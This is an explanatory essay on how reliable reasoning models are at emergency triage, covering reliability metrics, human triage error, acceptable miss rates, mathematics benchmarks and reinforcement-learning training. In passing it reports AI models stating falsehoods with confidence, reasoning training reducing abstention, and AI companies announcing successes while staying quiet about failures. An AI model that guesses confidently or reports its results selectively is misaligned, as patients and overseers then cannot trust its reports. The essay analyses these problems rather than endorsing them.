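# Capability and reliability of reasoning models in emergency medicine

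## Capability, reliability and the triage decision

A reasoning model is a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to write text in reply) trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. These models now solve mathematics problems that few mathematicians can, but their results are mixed when people ask them how urgently someone needs medical care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) found that OpenAI's consumer health service understated the urgency in 52% of its answers to emergency cases. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) disputes that figure and blames the test's forced multiple-choice format. The study log lists the model behind the service as a "thinking" version of GPT-5 mini, which is a reasoning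 model, though presumably not OpenAI's strongest.

The same kind of program can do research mathematics and still tell a patient in danger to wait a day. This seems odd partly because of how people measure capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right, often in a single run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that one model may fail on the same tasks every time while another with the same score fails at random. They also note that the average does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from a deleted database.

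### Triage and its scales

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care. In American hospitals a nurse usually does it with the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of US emergency departments use it.

The nurse works through four questions in a fixed order:

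- Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing? If so, the patient is level 1.
- Is the patient at high risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, level 2.
- How many types of resource will the patient probably need? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, none means level 5. A blood count and an electrolyte panel together count as one resource because both are laboratory tests; a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two.
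- Are the vital signs out of range? For an adult that means a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or blood oxygen below 92%. If so, the nurse reconsiders the level and may raise it.

Consumer tests tend to use a shorter scale. Ramaswamy and colleagues had ChatGPT Health pick one of four letters: A, monitor at home; B, see a doctor in the next few weeks; C, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours; D, go to the emergency room now. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 914 cases for testing urgency judgments, uses the same four levels.

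The hospital index ranks people who have already arrived, even at level 5, where one of the handbook's examples is a 42-year-old who feels fine but has lost an inhaler. The four-letter scale is for people at home deciding whether to go at all, so a good score on one scale is weak evidence about performance on the other.

One case in the ChatGPT Health test illustrates the triage decision. A 36-year-old with asthma has been wheezing for 12 hours, and four uses of a rescue inhaler have brought only partial relief. The patient's heart rate is 102, breathing rate 22, and blood oxygen 93 to 94%. Peak flow, a measure of how fast the patient can blow air out, is 320 litres a minute against a personal best of 520. Carbon dioxide in the blood is slightly raised, at 46 mmHg. This rise is easy to miss, but it suggests that the patient is tiring, because people in an asthma attack normally breathe fast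 and lower their carbon dioxide. Ramaswamy and colleagues read the combination as impending respiratory failure and give D as the correct answer.

On the hospital index, the same patient has two vital signs out of range, so the nurse must reconsider any level below 2. The handbook allows for judgment, and in one of its worked examples a patient with a heart rate of 102 and otherwise normal vital signs stays at level 3. This patient's breathing rate is also high and the inhaler is not helping, so level 2 looks safer.

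A case's reference answer is the level that clinicians agree on. Under-triage means assigning less urgency than the reference answer, and over-triage means assigning more. For the asthma patient, C is under-triage. At the ends of the scale only one kind of error is possible, since nothing is more urgent than D or less urgent than A. The reference answer is itself a judgment, and sometimes an uncertain one. Linzmayer and colleagues had five emergency physicians rate each case that lacked a usable label, and set aside 217 of their 914 cases because the physicians disagreed too much.

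Triage also differs from diagnosis because it requires a disposition, which here means a decision about where the patient should go and how soon. (Hospital staff use the word more narrowly, for admission, discharge or transfer at the end of a visit.) A model can get either the diagnosis or the disposition right and the other wrong. Another patient in the ChatGPT Health test was a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes whose blood tests met the criteria for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid caused by a lack of insulin. In one answer the service correctly described the pattern as "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" but chose C, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, when the reference answer was D. Linzmayer and colleagues complain that the widely used medical benchmarks test knowledge and diagnosis but seldom the choice of level of care.

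### Capability and the five parts of reliability

Capability is what a model can achieve on a task, usually reported as average accuracy or as success in at least one attempt. Reliability is how dependably it performs. Rabanser and colleagues split reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, a scheme they took from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. For triage, it helps to rename these parts slightly and add a fifth, responsiveness, which none of their twelve metrics measures.

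**Repeatability** is giving the same answer when the identical case is run again. If someone pastes the asthma case into five fresh conversations, a repeatable model returns the same letter each time, right or wrong. Many models do not, because a language model normally draws each next word at random from a set of likely ones. Developers often let users turn that randomness down to zero, but not for reasoning models. Even at zero, Rabanser and colleagues expect some variation from rounding errors and from the way servers bundle requests. They score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes or five failures out of five runs score 1, while three successes score 0.04.

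Published accuracy can hide this inconsistency. Linzmayer and colleagues ran every case five times and scored the most common answer, with ties going to the more urgent one. This is a sensible way to find a model's typical judgment, but when D is correct, a model that answers D three times and C twice scores the same as one that answers D every time, even though a patient who received one of the C answers would get the wrong advice.

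**Invariance** means giving the same answer when only the wording, format or a medically irrelevant detail changes. The asthma patient should get D whether the message describes a man or a woman, and whether it mentions the wheeze or the inhaler first. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote each case in 16 versions that varied race, gender and two other features. With the test results included, the service under-triaged 13 of the 16 asthma versions and triaged three correctly. The researchers ran each version only once, so any single difference between answers, including those three, could be due to a changed detail or to chance. Testing invariance properly therefore requires first measuring how repeatable the answers are when nothing changes.

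**Responsiveness** means changing the answer in the right direction, and by enough, when medically relevant evidence changes. If the inhaler cleared the wheeze and peak flow returned to 500, the advice should become less urgent. If oxygen saturation fell to 88%, a model that had answered C should change to D. The usual robustness tests hold the meaning of a task fixed and reward a model for keeping the same answer, so a model that ignored the patient's condition altogether would do well on them.

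**Calibration** is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. ChatGPT Health had to give a confidence from 0 to 100% with each letter. If it was well calibrated and gave 80% for the asthma patient and many others, about 80% of those answers should be correct. Discrimination means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Deferral, in which a model passes a case to a person instead of deciding, depends on discrimination because the model has to pick out the cases it would have got wrong.

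**Bounded harm** is a limit on how bad a system's errors can be. Telling the asthma patient to see a doctor tomorrow is a serious mistake, and telling them to stay home and monitor the wheeze is a worse one, but a plain count of under-triage treats the two alike. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. If a system behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%, an average would hide that harm.

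### How the parts come apart

A program that replied "go to the emergency department" to every message would be perfectly repeatable and perfectly invariant to rewording, and it would never under-triage anyone. *AcuityBench* has 527 cases with a single agreed answer, 262 of them emergencies, so the program would score 49.7% on them. If it reported 50% confidence each time, it would also be almost perfectly calibrated. Yet it would be useless, because it would send a person with a sore throat and a person with a stroke to the same queue. Only its lack of responsiveness, its lack of discrimination and its 50.3% over-triage rate would show this.

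Over-triage is less frightening than under-triage, but it also does harm, because every unnecessary arrival makes it a little harder to reach an asthma patient in time. US emergency departments had more than 143 million visits in 2018, and the Emergency Nurses Association describes crowding and long waits as a serious, long-standing problem.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two equally accurate models can still behave very differently, unless both are always right. A model that is always right is trivially consistent, and it can be fully confident without error. In their view, then, only a model this capable would bear out the objection that tracking reliability is a temporary need because sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway.

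Their consistency formula partly supports each side. A model that averages 60% accuracy can have a consistency anywhere from 0.04 (it has a 60% chance of getting each case right) to 1 (it always gets the same 60% of cases right). The minimum rises to 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. Greater capability therefore makes models more repeatable, but slowly, and at the accuracy triage models currently reach, two equally accurate models can still differ widely in consistency. The formula covers only repeatability. High accuracy on a fixed set of cases does not guarantee that a model will still be accurate when the cases are reworded, or that its remaining errors will be minor.

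### Success at least once and success every time

The measures pass@k and pass^k (read "pass hat k") capture much of the difference between being able to solve a problem and solving it dependably. If a model attempts the same task k times, pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests models as customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because the older pass@k suits work such as programming, where software tests can pick out the one attempt that works and failed attempts do little harm. A customer asking for a refund gets the result of a single attempt.

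If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, then

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

If a model has a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%, while the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 0.9⁵, or 59%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes pass@k as an upper bound on success under repeated sampling and pass^k as a lower bound on consistent performance.

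A patient who asks once has a 90% chance of getting the right advice. The 59% matters to whoever runs the service. It is the chance that five people with the same asthma attack, each asking once, all get the right advice, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one of them gets the wrong advice. The 99.999% is the chance that at least one of five answers is right. It would matter only if somebody could look over all five and recognise the right one, and a person who could do that would have little need for the model.

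Researchers do not know p, so they estimate both measures from repeated runs. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. Six successes in eight runs give a pass^2 estimate of 15/28, or 54%. Squaring 6/8 gives 56%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average. Researchers then average the estimates across tasks.

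A 90% average across patients can arise in more than one way. If a model has a 90% chance of being right on every patient, pass^5 is 59%. If it is always right on nine patients in ten and always wrong on the tenth, pass^5 and pass@5 are both 90%, because further attempts never produce a right answer for the tenth patient. Real models fall somewhere in between. GPT-4o, a 2024 model long since overtaken, succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in *τ-bench* in a single attempt and on about 25% in all of eight attempts. If it had had the same 61% chance of success on every task, the second figure would have been about 2%. Much of its failure was therefore concentrated in particular tasks, though a large part was random.

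Random and consistent triage errors need different remedies. Asking the model the same question several times and taking the majority answer will remove many random errors. This won't help if the model misjudges worsening asthma the same way every time. Finding that error requires testing the model on cases of worsening asthma.

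## How often human triage errs and what miss rate is acceptable

Triage nurses also often misjudge urgency. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits between 2016 and 2020 to the 21 emergency departments of Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a large health system. By their count, the triage nurse chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, with over-triage in 28.9% and under-triage in 3.3%.

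The 3.3% is low mainly because few visitors are critically ill. Of the patients who turned out to need a critical intervention, such as a breathing tube or certain emergency drugs, nurses put 65.9% at level 1 or 2 and 34.1% at levels 3 to 5. The patients at levels 3 to 5 included some in septic shock and some with strokes who needed clot-dissolving drugs. The disputed 52% for ChatGPT Health is also a share of emergencies, so the closest human figure is 34%. The comparison is loose because a nurse can see the patient and take vital signs, and a patient put at level 3 is already in the emergency department.

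Sax and colleagues also judged the nurses in hindsight, using an algorithm to compare each nurse's choice with the care later documented in the electronic record. A patient at level 3 counted as under-triaged if a critical intervention followed, and a patient at level 2 or 3 counted as over-triaged if staff used fewer than two types of resource. Clinicians who reviewed 200 records agreed with the algorithm on 96% of them, but the rule can count a correct decision as an error. Someone with a sudden, violent headache belongs at level 2, because the cause may be a bleed in the brain. If a CT scan is normal and the patient needs nothing else, the algorithm counts this as over-triage. Some of the under-triage is also doubtful. Nearly 12,000 of the under-triaged patients had received concentrated glucose, and in some of them blood sugar may have dropped only after triage. Sax and colleagues regard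 about a third of the under-triage, or 1.1% of all visits, as clinically meaningful.

Triage was less accurate for children in the same hospitals. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that nurses under-triaged 7.4% of children and over-triaged 58.5% across more than a million visits.

### Disagreement and delay

Under-triage rates varied threefold between hospitals and over-triage rates 2.5-fold, though some of that variation may reflect differences in their patients. Sax and colleagues note that the index relies on the nurse's judgment, which lowers agreement between raters. Physicians also disagree, so some *AcuityBench* cases have no agreed answer.

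Raw agreement can also overstate how reliable raters are, because some matches happen by chance. Nurses in the Kaiser study put 61% of patients at level 3, so two nurses who assigned levels at random in the recorded proportions would still match on about 45% of patients. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Two nurses who matched on 80% of these patients would have a kappa of about 0.64.

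Human triage may also vary with a patient's race. After adjustment for vital signs, other illnesses and many other factors, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than white patients. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the patient's race in a written case, because real patients differ in ways that records miss, but nobody can run that experiment on real patients.

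The harm from under-triage depends on what happens next. A second study, *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), followed 5,929 patients from the same hospitals who had a bleed around the brain, a tear in the aorta, or a heart attack of the type that shows clearly on an electrocardiogram (ECG). Nurses had under-triaged 36.7% of them. Under-triaged patients with a brain bleed waited 33 minutes longer for an order for blood-pressure drugs, and those with a torn aorta spent 64 minutes longer in the department before admission or transfer. For the heart attacks, under-triage changed the time to the ECG order by less than a minute. This is because these hospitals have a protocol for getting a rapid ECG for patients who might be having a heart attack, which doesn't protect someone at home whom a chatbot tells to wait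 until tomorrow.

### The dispute over diagnostic error

Doctors make further errors after triage, but how many is disputed. Newman-Toker, Peterson and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic errors in the emergency department*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), estimated that 5.7% of emergency visits involve a diagnostic error and that 0.2% lead to a preventable death. Nationally, that would mean about 7.4 million errors and 250,000 deaths a year.

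Nine emergency-medicine organisations objected to the report in the *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022). They traced the report's 5.7% error rate to two European studies. One counted unscheduled return visits at a hospital in the Canary Islands and found a rate of 4.1%. The other counted admitted patients in a Swiss hospital whose final diagnosis differed from the emergency department's, and found a rate of 12.3%. The organisations argue that a first diagnosis is often provisional, so a later change doesn't make it an error. They add that Spain had no residency training in emergency medicine until 2011 and that Switzerland still had none. The report's death rate came from one Canadian study in which a single patient died.

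The objection about deaths is strong. If one death makes 0.2%, the sample was about 500 patients, and one death in 500 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.005% to 1.1%. Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates* reports the review team's reply that two independent studies support a rate of 0.2 to 0.3%, and that the implied share of deaths due to misdiagnosis fits autopsy findings. This makes the team's estimate more plausible but not much more precise.

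*Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (Lin, Burke and colleagues, 2025) has better American figures, though only for people aged 65 and over. The researchers examined 302,837 Medicare hospital admissions for ten dangerous conditions and found that in 4.5% of cases, an emergency department had sent the patient home in the previous nine days. Some of those visits had nothing to do with the later illness, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which similar people visit in any nine days, which left 3.2%. The result ranged from 2.1% for spontaneous bleeding within the skull to 15.6% for spinal abscess. The method cannot count people who went home and died there, or distinguish careless discharges from reasonable ones.

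### Miss rates that doctors accept

The clearest accepted miss rates are for chest pain. Doctors usually count major adverse cardiac events, meaning death, a heart attack, or a procedure to open or bypass a coronary artery, within about a month. Weinstock, Finnerty and Pallaci (*Time to Move On*, 2019) report that the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) accepts a miss rate of 1 to 2%, while most emergency physicians want less than 1%.

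According to *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm*, the 1% figure comes from a survey of emergency physicians, and the 2% figure from an analysis by Kline and colleagues that weighed missed diagnoses against the harm of further testing. The 1% therefore reflects what doctors feel able to tolerate, while the 2% is an attempt to work out what is best for patients.

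Many doctors tolerate a much lower miss rate for major adverse cardiac events than ACEP's 1 to 2%. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, surveyed 126 clinicians at an online conference. Half would accept only 0.01 to 0.1%, and 31% were comfortable with ACEP's range. The group was small and self-selected, and Samuels and colleagues suspect that fear of lawsuits partly explains the answers.

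Weinstock and colleagues think the field is wrong to count procedures that reopen an artery as missed events. They describe a 65-year-old man with chest pressure on exertion who sees his cardiologist, has a catheter test the following week and then has his artery reopened. That would usually be called good care, but if an emergency department had sent him home to see the same cardiologist, the procedure would have counted as a missed event. Samuels and colleagues cite a validation study in which 58% of the events were procedures of this kind.

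Comparing these rates with a model's score can also mislead, because a chest-pain miss rate is usually a share of the patients sent home, while a triage test usually reports a share of the emergencies. *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out* shows how much the two can differ. The researchers calculated four chest-pain scores from histories that patients entered on a computer. Under one score, 416 patients were low-risk, and four of them (0.96%) went on to have an event, just inside the 1% limit. Yet across the four scores, between 3 and 9 of every 100 patients with an event would have been classified as low-risk.

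The gap grows as emergencies become rarer. If 1% of the people who write to a consumer health service have an emergency, telling them all to stay at home would miss every emergency. The miss rate among the people reassured would be 1%, which satisfies ACEP's figure. A fair standard for such a service must therefore include the share of emergencies it misses.

### A threshold for calling something an emergency

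An acceptable miss rate depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Let p be the probability that a patient has an emergency. Sending the patient to hospital has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and telling the patient to wait has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Going is the better advice when

p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

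If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If it is 10 times as bad, the threshold is about 9%, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, about 0.1%.

*Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score* cites a survey of about 300 general practitioners, most of whom would accept at most 50 unnecessary referrals for each patient with an acute coronary problem. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, a Dutch survey, gives a maximum of 25 to 50. These limits are averages over everyone referred. With 50 unnecessary referrals per case, one referred patient in 51 has the disease, and the lowest-risk patient referred has a risk below 2%. A doctor who worked at that limit would therefore be treating a miss as more than 50 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

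A model that picks the most likely answer will break this rule. For the asthma patient in the ChatGPT Health test, it might put the chance that D (go to the emergency room now) is correct at 30% and the chance that C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) is correct at 70%. It would then answer C, even though D is the better advice if a miss is only three times as bad as a false alarm. The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. If a model gives a 1% risk for patients whose real risk is 5%, it will keep people at home who should have gone to the emergency room.

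False alarms waste trips and can also harm patients. They add to crowding, and the 2023 study by Sax and colleagues cites research linking long waits to higher mortality. Samuels and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that 4% of inpatients picked up at least one infection in hospital, and they list falls, false-positive tests and unnecessary procedures among the other risks. More testing does not always find more disease. Lin and colleagues point to efforts to catch spinal abscesses that led to more tests but no better accuracy. As a department fills up, each extra arrival does more harm to the other patients, which raises C(false alarm) and therefore the threshold.

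### How many emergencies a test needs

Suppose a model gets through n emergencies without missing one. Its true miss rate, q, could still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − q)^n, and the upper 95% bound on q is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. Showing a miss rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 emergencies without a miss, or about 475 with one miss. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 without a miss. *AcuityBench* has 262 emergencies with an agreed answer, so even a perfect score on them would leave an upper bound of 1.1% on the miss rate.

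A good model can easily fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 emergencies without missing one. Clinical trials need large samples for the same reason. The Asian trial that traced the 1% and 2% figures needed 4,260 patients to show that a faster way of ruling out heart attacks was no more than 1.5 percentage points worse than usual care.

Independence here means that once the overall miss rate is known, the result on one case doesn't help predict the result on another. Rewritten versions of the same case are not independent. All 16 versions of the asthma case that included test results had the same slightly raised carbon dioxide, so a model will tend to pass or fail them together, depending on whether it understands what that finding means. ChatGPT Health failed 13 of them. Passing all 16 would therefore be little more evidence of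 a low miss rate than passing one.

Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size. If each case has m versions and the results within a case have correlation ρ, then n answers are worth roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Take 20 emergencies in 16 versions each, which gives 320 answers, and suppose the model gets them all right. With no correlation the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.9%. With a correlation of 0.5 the 320 answers are worth about 38, and the bound is about 8%. With perfect correlation they are worth 20, and the bound is 14%. Lin and colleagues made a similar allowance when they calculated their error rates, because patients at one hospital share its doctors and habits.

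The test cases also have to resemble the emergencies that occur in practice. In the 2025 Kaiser study, only 48% of patients with a torn aorta came in complaining of chest pain, and only 46% of those with a bleed around the brain complained of a headache. Even if 300 textbook cases of these conditions were independent of one another, they could still fail to represent about half of the patients.

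## What success in hard mathematics shows

Reasoning models have made their clearest gains in mathematics. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. Epoch now regards the tier as saturated, meaning it is too easy to distinguish between the best models.

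The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Of the 50 original Tier 4 problems, Epoch corrected 12 and removed seven. Expert mathematicians had vetted these problems, and each was supposed to have one definite answer. The reference answers in a triage test depend on clinical judgment, so they need at least as much checking.

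### Who has confirmed the results

In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes the olympiad's president, who said that the organisation could not validate the methods, the amount of computing power used or the reproducibility of the results.

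Attempts at First Proof, a set of unpublished problems from mathematicians' own research, have had closer scrutiny. OpenAI published attempts at all ten first-round problems in February 2026, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts found an error in one that the company had been confident about. For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and sent the resulting 39 proofs to 30 referees. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

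The largest and least settled claim comes from OpenAI, which on 6 October 2026 published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written mostly by a model it has not released. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

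Some of the proofs have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports 300 checked results for the 719 remaining manuscripts, or 42%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts problems instead and reports checks for only 127 of the 372, or 34%. Even a checked proof may prove the wrong thing if its formal statement doesn't match the original problem, and Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched.

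Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but worries about the unchecked ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). That seems fair, because the checked results alone would have been far beyond any model two years earlier, and the error rate of the rest is unknown.

### Training on answers that a computer can check

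Much of this ability comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program gets a reward for good results and changes so as to earn more of it. The leading companies keep their full methods secret, but a widely used published version works like this:

1. The model receives a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass certain tests.
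2. It writes several attempts, say eight, each with its own chain of reasoning.
3. The checker gives each correct attempt 1 and each incorrect attempt 0.
4. The training program subtracts the group's average. If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones score +0.75 and the others −0.25.
5. The program adjusts the model so that the words in the positive attempts become more likely and the words in the negative ones less likely.
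6. The cycle repeats over a large collection of problems.

If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so it learns mainly from problems it already solves some of the time. The reward also depends only on the final answer, so an attempt that reaches the right number through bad reasoning gets the same reward as one that reasons soundly.

Reinforcement learning raises a model's chance of success on a single attempt, which is what a patient needs. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given a large number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions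 it could already find occasionally.

Others dispute that conclusion. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, point out that a model given hundreds of attempts at a numerical question will sometimes get the right answer by luck. When they counted only attempts with sound reasoning, the trained models outperformed the base models. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a model for much longer and found that it could solve some tasks the original model had failed on every attempt.

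Both sides accept that training can raise a model's chance of solving a problem, and for triage this matters more than the dispute. If the chance rises from 30% to 90%, accuracy triples and the consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues rises from 0.16 to 0.64. But if Yue and colleagues are right, training can also turn a problem that the model solved one time in a hundred into one that it never solves, so asking again would no longer reveal the error.

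### Many attempts and one checker

A checker is also useful after training. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. Over 20 attempts, it has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8²⁰), and the checker can then pick out a correct answer. Without a checker, choosing one of the 20 answers at random gives only a 20% chance of getting a correct one.

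A checker can make mistakes and still help, but how much depends on the difficulty of the problem. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, and suppose that correct attempts always pass the check while incorrect ones pass with probability f. If the model keeps trying until something passes, the chance that the accepted answer is correct is

p / [p + (1 − p) × f]

With p at 20% and f at 5%, this is 83%. With p at 1% it falls to 17%, because there are many more wrong answers for each right one, and some of them pass the checker. Research mathematics, where most attempts fail, therefore needs a very strict checker. Another language model may not be reliable enough. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's October manuscripts, and it called one of the main results "a serious hallucination".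 The disagreement between the two models doesn't show which is right.

The mathematics problems a model solves can vary a good deal between runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, on 48 problems from the uncorrected set. The model solved six problems in each run, but only four (8%) in both and eight (17%) in at least one, though the two runs used different software around the model.

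The best example is FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures that were all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose them as especially interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. The checking program runs on a separate system that the model cannot alter, and it accepts a submission only if it proves or disproves exactly the stated conjecture and uses no extra assumptions.

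Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a benchmark run in which each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets and some with changes to the software around it. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures.

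| Conjecture | Benchmark run | All completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | solved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | solved | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | solved, but over budget | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | not solved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | not solved | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | not solved | 0 of 172 |

Repeated attempts found new solutions. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Selection among attempts is clearest in Conjectures 548 and 571, where two of the three attempts at each produced nothing and the checker kept the other.

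The table also shows that the calculation with 20 attempts fails because Astra's chance of success varied between conjectures. Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7%. With a 7% chance on every conjecture, it would have been almost impossible for it to succeed in all six attempts at one of them. It had a high chance on a couple of conjectures and little or none on most. It had no successes in 172 attempts at the other 56, which by the rule of three puts its average chance on them below about 1.7%. At that rate, even 20 attempts at each would be expected to solve fewer than a third of them.

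These scores probably understate Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean is a large job in itself. An OpenAI model's 18-page proof of another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone, many of them in OpenAI's October release. OpenAI had tried its model on about 4,000 problems for that release. It reports on 372 of them, about 9%, and has not said which ones failed. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures.

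Astra's failures in Epoch's test did no harm, because an attempt that ran out of money produced no accepted proof that anyone could mistake for a solution. But when ChatGPT Health wrongly told an asthma patient in danger to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, its answer looked no different from a correct one.

### What triage lacks

A patient seeking triage advice from a model asks once and then acts on the reply. No program can reject a wrong reply the way the proof checker Lean rejects a bad proof. A doctor could review the reply, but doing so properly would mean triaging the patient.

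The patient's later outcome is a poor check on the advice. It comes too late to help that person, and the service may never learn of it, because someone who gets worse may go to an unconnected hospital or die at home. A good outcome also doesn't show that the advice was good. Suppose 10% of patients with certain symptoms would come to serious harm if they waited. If a service told all of them to wait, 90% would still avoid serious harm, which would make the advice look much better than it was.

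Developers can still use a checker during training, though it won't be available when a real patient writes in. They could collect cases with an urgency level that physicians agree on, like those in *AcuityBench*, and reward a model for matching it. This should raise single-attempt success on similar cases, which is a good reason to expect triage models to improve. But the model would also learn any mistakes the physicians shared, and a simple right-or-wrong reward would treat all errors the same, however dangerous they were.

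### Guessing and abstaining

When there is no checker, it matters more whether a model can detect when it lacks the answer. Many tests don't reward a model for reporting this. FrontierMath awards one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or no answer, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model that uses up two-thirds of its allowance must also submit an answer.

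Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that scoring of this kind is one reason why models state falsehoods with confidence. Their remedy is to tell the model a confidence threshold t and to score accordingly, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

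p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, an error costs 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure should abstain.

Training for reasoning seems to make models worse at declining to answer when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that have no good answer, for instance because a necessary fact is missing or the question assumes something false. Reasoning training lowered the models' ability to abstain by 24% on average, and the drop extended to mathematics and science. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) found that standard reinforcement learning could cut a model's refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80%. This is worrying for triage, where the first message often leaves out the deciding fact.

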